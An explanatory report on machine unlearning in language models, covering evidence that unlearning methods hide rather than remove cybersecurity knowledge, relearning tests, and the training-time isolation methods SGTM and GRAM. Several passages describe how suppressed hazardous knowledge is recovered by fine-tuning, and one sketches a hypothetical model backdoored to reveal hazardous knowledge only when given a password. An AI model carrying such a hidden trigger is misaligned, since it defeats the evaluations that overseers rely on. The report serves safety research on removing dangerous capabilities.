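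Some harmful knowledge may lie entirely in directions that harmless knowledge also uses, and a larger or better sample can't solve that problem. If $g_u$ points exactly opposite to $g_r$, their signs differ in every weight, so masking removes the whole update, and so does projection. If the activation for France were $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, CIR would have nothing left to train on. In real models, the signs of the two gradients agree for about half the weights, so masking usually leaves many weights to change. Ronchetti found that 92% of the dimensions remain free, but harmful activations may hardly use them.

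His results for different levels of protection suggest that this constraint is real. The table shows the results for Qwen as the protected share of the harmless activations rises.

| Share protected | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.7% | 72.0% |
| 95% | 48.0% | 72.9% |
| 99% | 49.3% | 73.7% |
| Before unlearning | 49.3% | 73.9% |

As the projection protects more, general performance recovers and the forgetting disappears. Ronchetti found the same pattern wherever WMDP accuracy fell substantially. Shared directions would produce this pattern, but both tests are multiple-choice, so the adapter may just have made the models worse at that format. He also edited only the last layers, and the knowledge might be easier to separate in earlier ones.

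Sondej and Yang expect the problem to be most serious for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. A fact about one virus appears in few texts, while the representations behind deception may be active on many, so a method that discards whatever is common would discard its target too. When Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn cruelty using questions and answers about animal abuse, masking helped somewhat, meta-learning made no difference, and the choice of loss mattered more than either. A co-author later reported, in the discussion of the progress report, that a more selective method had reduced a model's tendency to make threats with little damage to general performance. Further training on threats still brought the behaviour back.

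## Inside 23 models trained to forget cybersecurity

A behaviour that returns after further training may never have left the model. Unlearning can suppress knowledge, so that the weights still hold it but the model no longer shows it in its answers, or remove it from the weights. Both lower a test score, and the knowledge can return after either, because a model can relearn what was removed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity, and compared their neurons with those of the original models. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

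The test was WMDP-cyber, which contains 1,987 of the 3,668 questions in WMDP, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The results depend heavily on how a researcher puts these questions to a model.

### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

The usual test gives the model a question with four answers labelled A to D and records which letter the model assigns the highest probability. By this measure, unlearning seemed to have worked. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that accuracy across the 23 checkpoints fell towards chance while general performance held up. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study.

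Shone and Dunlap also used a measure without letters. It takes the options out of the prompt, computes the probability that the model gives to the full text of each answer, and ranks the four. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the logarithm of that probability is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

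Making every answer less likely by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.008 and the three wrong ones 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. If unlearning makes all four a thousand times less likely, the right answer is still four times as likely as the next one, even though the loss on it has risen by 6.9, which looks like thorough forgetting. A model can also fail the letter test for reasons that have little to do with cybersecurity, because it has to match an answer to its letter, and unlearning may damage that skill.

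In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, even though unlearning was supposed to remove those answers.

"Most" could mean just over half, though, and a model at that level could have lost a good deal of what it knew. A model that had forgotten everything would still rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time. One that knew only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14$, or half of them, right. A model might also rank the right answer first because of its wording, since a correct statement often sounds more natural than an invented alternative. Running the same ranking on a model that had never seen cybersecurity text would show how much the wording matters.

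The threshold also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge. According to 凤凰网, models unlearned with K-FADE or CUT still ranked the right answer first in 32% to 47% of cases, which is above chance. If unlearning works by disturbing the model's computation, it can disrupt a ranking as well as a choice of letter.

Ranking an answer first is also much easier than using it. Someone who recognises the right name for an attack technique in a list may be unable to explain the technique, let alone carry it out. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help with a cyberattack. The count of 14 is also not direct evidence about Anthropic's commercial systems, because the checkpoints are open-weight research models.

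### A switch that responds to the topic

In models trained with the methods that scored best on the letter test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text, Infobae reports. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger, which here is the topic of cybersecurity. The disturbance is part of how the model now processes such text, not feigned ignorance.

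Each neuron in an MLP adds its value vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. Suppose the running total contains a signal of size 3 for the right answer, and a neuron firing at its normal strength adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to that signal. The next layer rescales the total before using it, say to length 1, so the answer signal becomes $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 0.1^2}$, almost exactly 1. If the neuron fires 50 times as strongly, its vector has length 5, and the answer signal shrinks to $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2}$, about 0.51. At 100 times, it is about 0.29.

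In this example, the weights that produce the answer haven't changed. They still contribute a signal of size 3, but the later layers decode it less reliably. On a question about cooking, the neuron barely fires and the model works as before.

A switch like this would satisfy RMU's objective very well. A few neurons that respond to the topic and write one strong vector can push forget examples in a meaningless direction and leave retain examples alone. It would be far harder to reach the same loss by finding the weights behind thousands of facts and undoing each one.

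The benchmark's design also favours the switch, because developers are not supposed to train on its questions. A method that deleted exactly the facts in its forget set would leave the model able to answer questions about facts the set omitted. To lower the whole score, unlearning has to generalise to facts outside its training text, and reacting to the topic is an easy way to do that. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a technique that really erased dangerous information might do poorly on current tests. If they are right, developers who choose a method by its WMDP score will tend to select for suppression.

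This kind of suppression leaves text on other topics alone, but it applies to cybersecurity in general, much of which is harmless. A lesson on fixing a security flaw would probably trigger the same neurons as a plan to exploit it.

### Answers suppressed in the last layers

In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer still seems to form in the middle layers and then be displaced near the output. The neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text. According to 凤凰网, unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, and several hundred times with TAR.

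Because these neurons respond to everything, the damage reaches other subjects. Suppose one of them makes the word "port" less likely. That would hide some answers about network connections, but it would also make the model worse at predicting a sentence about ships. A retain term can counteract such losses only where the retain set includes similar sentences.

Late suppression is unsurprising given the training objectives. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all measure forgetting by the probability the model assigns to the answer at the output. A change near the output lowers that probability directly, while an earlier change has to pass through layers that may compensate for it. The loss doesn't distinguish a model that can't work out the answer from one that works it out and then suppresses it.

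In these checkpoints, ascent and NPO seem to suppress knowledge, as RMU does, but less selectively than the methods triggered by the topic. This blurs a distinction in the survey by Ren and colleagues, which classed RMU as suppression but ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge.

Two years earlier, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) had reported signs of the same thing in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made two open models with 7 billion weights forget ten well-known concepts each, as earlier work had done with Harry Potter. They used two methods, gradient difference and training on preferred and rejected answers. They then restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time, and measured how much of the change in outputs this reversed. A score of 1 means the outputs matched the original model's again, and 0 means they came no closer to them.

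Restoring the value vectors, the MLP weights that many researchers think store facts, gave scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the MLP coefficients together with the outputs of the attention components gave scores that peaked above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the model retrieves the stored knowledge, not the knowledge itself. They also found that the more a model's answers about the forgotten concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed.

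The first score is better evidence than the second. The value vectors are weights, so the first result suggests that unlearning did not work mainly by changing them. But the coefficients and attention outputs are activations from running the original model on the same question. Putting them into the unlearned model gives it part of the computation of a model that can answer correctly. The outputs would improve even if unlearning had destroyed everything needed to produce those activations. The high scores therefore show where the two models' computations differ, but are weaker evidence that the unlearned model still holds the fact.

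### Facts that came back after training on other facts

Relearning tests avoid this problem because they use only the unlearned model. However, the extra training may teach the model the answers. If someone retrains a model on facts about viruses and then asks about closely related ones, it may score well by inferring the answers from the facts it was just taught.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in 2024 to rule this out, and Roger, in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), describes it:

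1. Choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, and unlearn all of them.
2. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers to some of them.
3. Ask about the rest.

The fine-tuning should get the model to try to answer again. If unlearning removed the remaining facts, accuracy on them should stay low even when the model tries.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers, using four datasets. The first paired major events with the years they happened. The second used MMLU, with no subject appearing in both the training and the test questions. The third was WMDP, filtered to remove questions that test a skill or repeat a fact. The fourth consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which they had to teach the models first.

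凤凰网 reports that after the fine-tuning, accuracy on the facts left out of it returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Roger writes that no method came close to halving that accuracy on any of the datasets, even at settings strong enough to start destroying the model. He considers current unlearning much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

Correct guesses make these figures harder to interpret. Suppose a model originally answered 60% of four-option questions correctly. Recovering 88% of that means scoring about 53%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model has regained about 28 of the 35 points that reflected knowledge, or roughly four-fifths. A model that had lost all of that knowledge would still keep 42% of its original accuracy by guessing. Halving accuracy would therefore be close to complete removal, and a model whose accuracy did not halve may still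 have lost some knowledge.

A commenter on Roger's post raised a more basic objection. Removing everything a model knew about Harry Potter might leave a gap of a particular shape, and a little training on the subject could then restore all of it. The recovery would not show that the knowledge had still been in the model after the removal. Roger replied that a gap so easily filled would offer little protection, because someone misusing the model could fill it too.

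The random birth years are a stronger answer to this objection, because an invented name gives no hint of the year. If training on some people helps a model pick the right year for others, the weights must still contain information about those years. The objection is stronger for a subject such as biology, where the facts are related and the remaining knowledge can help to reconstruct what was removed.

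Low accuracy after relearning does not prove removal either. Roger points out that a model trained to resist fine-tuning could reveal hazardous knowledge only when given a password, so its accuracy would be low even though all of the knowledge was still in the weights. He reports that TAR, which is meant to resist fine-tuning, did not resist another common form of it. Accuracy can also stay low because the attack was weak, as may have happened with the larger model in LACUNA's test of planted personal data.

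Relearning therefore gives better evidence when knowledge returns than when it doesn't. It also reveals little about how the model had suppressed the knowledge. Finding that out requires examining its internals, as Shone and Dunlap did.

### What the changed neurons locate

In some of the 23 models, undoing a small part of the changes from unlearning restored some of the lost answers, while undoing randomly chosen changes had almost no effect.

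This result alone is equally consistent with removal. If a small group of neurons had stored the answers and unlearning had erased them, restoring the neurons' old values would also bring the answers back. Other evidence is needed to distinguish the two explanations. The neurons fire much more strongly after unlearning, which would be unexpected if their stored content had been erased. In most of the models, the right answer still ranked first before anyone reversed the unlearning, and in some it was still visible in the middle layers.

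In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to study how models recall single facts. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, according to 凤凰网. A small group of neurons is therefore unlikely to store the answers to hundreds of different questions, but it is enough to disturb the processing of all of them.

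So these unlearning methods made a small, localised change that can be found by comparing the unlearned model with the original. But the changed part blocks the knowledge rather than storing it, so finding it doesn't show a developer where the model keeps what it knows about cyberattacks. This could explain LACUNA's low precision scores, because unlearning that adds a block need not change the storage weights more than other weights.

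This makes attribution ambiguous. Suppose a developer looks for the neurons whose change best explains the drop in the WMDP score, trains only those in the next model, and sees the score drop again. The second drop could mean that the neurons store the knowledge, or equally that they are a convenient place to block its use. In a milder version of this problem, Guo and colleagues trained the parts of a model that extract an answer and found that a differently worded question could still retrieve the fact.

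Locating the stored facts might not solve the problem either. In Llama 3.1, one late neuron makes the name "John" more likely both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of cases or fewer. This neuron also has a clear meaning, since it adds the same name both times, but weakening it to remove the password cracker would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

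This kind of sharing differs from superposition, where unrelated features overlap because a layer has too few neurons. A larger model might have less superposition, but many dangerous facts would still consist of ordinary names, numbers and words that also appear in harmless facts. A developer could avoid the damage by changing only the combination of neurons specific to the dangerous fact, but would have to find that combination for each fact.

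Switching off neurons that actually take part in recalling a fact can make a model give a related but wrong answer. When Shone and Dunlap did this for the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author, 凤凰网 reports. It had lost the specific answer and gave one that fit the remaining clues. A model that had lost its knowledge of cybersecurity might likewise choose plausible wrong answers over the right one. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, however, the right answer mostly kept its rank among the options.

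These findings do not prove that removal is impossible. They apply to the particular models and methods in the study, as the business magazine Inc. Russia notes. A method that removed facts one by one, rather than trying to lower the score on a whole topic, might behave quite differently. But Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the forget set. They suggest separating such knowledge from the rest while the model is still learning it.

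## SGTM and GRAM: deciding during training where knowledge is stored

Gradient masking can keep knowledge of a subject in separate weights while the model learns it. The developer reserves some weights before training, lets text on the subject change only those weights, and deletes them at the end, so nobody has to work out where the model stored the knowledge. LACUNA and the work on the Wikipedia biology models used masks like these to study unlearning, but the technique was invented to remove knowledge.

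Data filtering, the obvious alternative to masking, leaves the unwanted text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training. A developer who can label text well enough to mask it could also filter it out, so masking is only worth using if it has other advantages. Its developers claim that it copes better with unwanted text that nobody labelled, and that a single training run can produce versions of the model with and without the knowledge.

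### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Training computes gradients backwards, starting from the loss and multiplying slopes layer by layer. Gradient routing also multiplies chosen slopes by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

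Here $v$ is a value inside the network, such as a neuron's activation, and the sum covers every value $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. The tilde marks a gradient altered in this way. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, the gradient can't pass from that $u$ back to $v$, so the weights that produce $v$ get no update through that path. The $\alpha$ values don't change the forward pass, which is the computation from input to prediction.

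In one demonstration, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights on web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one of the numbers that pass between the middle layers. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words, although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California".

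Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, using the 20% that mention forests, trees or woodland as the forget set. They added extra neurons to the model, routed selected words from the forget set to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled every forget story, filtering was the most durable method, and retraining on just 64 forget stories undid most of RMU's forgetting. When they labelled only some of the stories, routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But routing also damaged performance on the retain set, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

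Deletion was even more disruptive in a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Biology became visibly more damaged than web text only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. After the researchers then retrained the model on two biology examples, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

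### Absorption

In these experiments, the reserved neurons learned more than the researchers had routed to them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

1. Labelled text creates features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features are also active on related text that nobody labelled, and they improve the model's predictions there.
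3. Because the model already predicts that text fairly well, the other weights have less reason to learn the same thing.

The last step is plausible because the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the reserved weights raise the probability of a virology term from 0.1 to 0.9. The slope then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the gradient on all the other weights becomes about nine times smaller.

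This explanation requires the reserved weights to take part in predictions on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate module for each kind of text, uses only one module per layer at a time, so unlabelled forget stories went through the module for retained text. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the forget module raised the forget loss only when they had labelled every forget story.

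### How SGTM handles each kind of text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to make gradient routing less damaging. The original routing method blocks gradients at the activations, which also changes what earlier layers learn, and it still lets forget text alter the matrices that write each layer's output. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual, then discards those for the protected weights.

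A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and anything it is unsure about stays unlabelled.

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget text | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |
| Labelled as retain text | Reserved weights set to zero | All except the reserved weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The model was already trained without them on the labelled retain text, so deleting them should do little harm. Unlabelled text gets no special treatment, so only absorption can keep the unwanted part of it out of the other weights.

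### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens and tried to remove Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses part of the forget set.

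Filtering worked well only when it removed all the Spanish stories. When it missed a few, the filtered model's forget loss dropped quickly, while SGTM's fell much more slowly. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the other weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the SGTM model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked. Leakage for a filtered model is 100% by definition, because it learns from missed text in the ordinary way.

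Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging for larger models, but the range is narrow and Spanish is easy to isolate, since many of its words never appear in English stories. The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting weights can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss exaggerates the forgetting. The researchers corrected for this in their other comparisons by fitting one adjustable number per vocabulary item after deletion, but not when they measured leakage.

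Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption by turning off all the masks and measuring the gradients on new stories. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. In the other weights, the gradients were similar in size, though slightly larger for English. So unlabelled Spanish would still update the weights that the developer intends to keep. They suspect that the direction of these gradients matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

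SGTM's weakness was that it performed worse in English than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. But at any given English loss, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model, so weaker general performance can't explain all of its forgetting.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

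The second experiment used real labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Articles on medicine also contain some biology, so they compared SGTM with a weak filter, which omits only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also omits articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

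The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less compute the ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology. A negative penalty means the method did better than ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
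| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more general articles in place of the missing ones. Next to the weak filter, then, SGTM cost more than its own 5% penalty suggests. (Shilov and colleagues also give this penalty as 6%.)

On related subjects, SGTM's results fell between those of the two filters. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM removed the biology inside medical articles while keeping some of the medicine, whereas the strict filter discards all the medicine. But the reserved weights may also have stored some of the medicine, and the loss on medical articles doesn't separate how much biology was removed from how much medicine was.

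To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until their biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. Relearning took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either the strict filter or SGTM.

Part of that durability might come from SGTM's weaker general performance. To check this, the researchers started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints whose loss on general knowledge was similar to SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, although most of it was slow to return.

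The original version of gradient routing did much worse on the same task. Its final losses on both biology and the other subjects were roughly those the weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training.

SGTM in this form can't also supply a useful biology model. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, so the reserved weights had never learned the subject properly. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by reserving more units and letting biology articles change some shared weights. These changes also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

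### Separate modules in GRAM

A developer might want to give a vaccine laboratory access to a model's virology knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking users' credentials and using small modules trained with gradient routing to detect risky output. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, store the knowledge itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio, a software company, developed with the AI company Anthropic.

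For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module made up of extra neurons in every MLP layer. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the model works well whichever modules are present. Deleting a module removes its subject from the model. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules yields $2^4 = 16$ configurations.

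In a test on children's stories, letting the general weights learn from sensitive text more often improved performance on the topics the researchers kept, but also on the topics they deleted. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the share of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A model that reaches the loss an ordinary model had halfway through training scores 0.5. As the general weights went from never learning from sensitive text to always learning from it, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on deleted topics. For their main tests on scientific text, the researchers let the general weights learn from about half of the sensitive material.

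### Comparison with filtering, LoRA and later unlearning

The story experiment used a model with 26 million weights and put four of 48 story topics in separate modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other methods:

- Data filtering trains a new model for each configuration.
- LoRA trains a general model without the sensitive text, freezes it and learns each sensitive topic in a small adapter.
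- MaxEnt starts from an ordinary trained model and teaches it to spread its probabilities evenly across tokens on forget text.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

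GRAM and filtering differ by less than 0.03 in every column, and their error ranges overlap. LoRA scores lowest on both the removed topics and general topics, so some of its apparent forgetting is general weakness. MaxEnt lost almost all of its effect after relearning.

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing ordinary English. A ratio of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean a model has 78% of the topic-specific knowledge.

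The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised programming. GRAM and LoRA again came close to filtering in what they removed and in how well the removal survived retraining. GRAM needed one training run to cover the five configurations in the comparison, instead of the five that filtering needed. As before, models treated with MaxEnt recovered most of the suppressed knowledge when retrained, but MaxEnt was the only post-training unlearning method the researchers tested.

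When the labels are complete, LoRA is a strong alternative to GRAM. Its general model is never trained on the sensitive text, so deleting an adapter restores exactly the model that filtering the data would have produced. GRAM had an advantage when modules were combined. Virology performance stayed the same with all four GRAM modules turned on, while adding all four LoRA adapters together lowered performance in every subject. Most other combinations have not been tested.

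GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training text for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to remove. GRAM kept all its modules active on unlabelled text and scored 0.60 on those subjects, but its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. This result is consistent with absorption, although the researchers did not test that mechanism directly.

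They removed those labels at random, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A real classifier is more likely to miss an unusual kind of document altogether, such as a dangerous protocol written in informal language. The reserved weights would then have few labelled examples to learn the right features from. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion weights

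Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and scaled the amount of training text in proportion. They tested the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. Retraining recovered less of the removed knowledge in larger models.

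This is probably because a small model learns mainly general language from any text, including papers on nuclear physics. A larger model learns more of what is specific to the subject, which it can't get from general text alone. The researchers ran each method only once at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

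Although the gap widens with model size, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The gap is relative because each compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge would care about the absolute level.

### Choosing and labelling the categories

A developer has to decide before training which subjects need their own weights. If a danger becomes apparent only after training, there is no module to delete, and the developer must again choose between retraining and ordinary unlearning. Reserving modules for many subjects in advance would help, but only against dangers that somebody has thought of. In the story experiment, raising the number of modules from 4 to 20 left general performance about the same and made removal only slightly weaker.

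Absorption makes incomplete labels less of a problem. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless. With SGTM, a developer could label only the clear cases and leave the rest unlabelled.

Removing a module still removes harmless knowledge along with the harmful. The virology module learned from virology papers in general, including whatever they taught about vaccines and diagnosis. Access control lets a vaccine laboratory use the model with the module in place, but a student without credentials loses the harmless knowledge too. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing could isolate a narrower set of capabilities, though they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on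 it. Neither SGTM nor GRAM has yet separated dangerous virology from the rest of virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also says that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Getting the knowledge back

A capable model might derive the missing knowledge from what it still knows, or a user might supply it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as data filtering to prompts that supply the knowledge, and recommend using SGTM alongside other safeguards.

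A commenter on the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that removal would still be useful. A company that runs its own model can watch for users who paste in large amounts of virology. Having the model process that material also costs an attacker more than asking a model that already contains the knowledge. The argument seems right for a model that runs on a company's servers, but it is much weaker for open-weight models, since nobody can monitor what people type into a copy on their own computer.

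Open-weight models would also benefit most from deletion, because users can remove refusals and filters but can't switch on a module that the developer deleted before release. According to AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has named the research as a promising way to make such models safer.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Commercial models go through further training to follow instructions and behave well, which could preserve or erode the separation between modules. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, not whether a model without its virology module could help someone with a dangerous task.

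### Why ordinary models lack a removable module

The deletion works because the masks determined during training which weights would hold the subject. A developer working with an ordinary model has no corresponding set of weights to delete, and GRAM provides no way to find one. LACUNA's reference method also depended on saved masks.

Still, at the sizes tested, a model could store most of what it learned about virology in a removable part and predict general text about as well as an ordinary model. As in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, heavy entanglement therefore seems to result more from how developers train models than from anything the network requires.

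Strictly separating subjects hurt performance in both methods, which suggests why ordinary training mixes them. GRAM performed better on the topics it kept when the general weights could learn from them too, and SGTM learned biology poorly until Shilov and colleagues let it change some shared weights. Sharing weights lowers the loss, and ordinary training does not favour keeping subjects apart.

RMU and MaxEnt started from models trained in this ordinary way, and the knowledge came back quickly with both. Each experiment included only one such method, so the results don't rule out a better method applied after training. The LoRA results offer a partial solution for existing models. A developer can put new sensitive knowledge in an adapter and remove it cleanly, but this doesn't remove what the model learned before.
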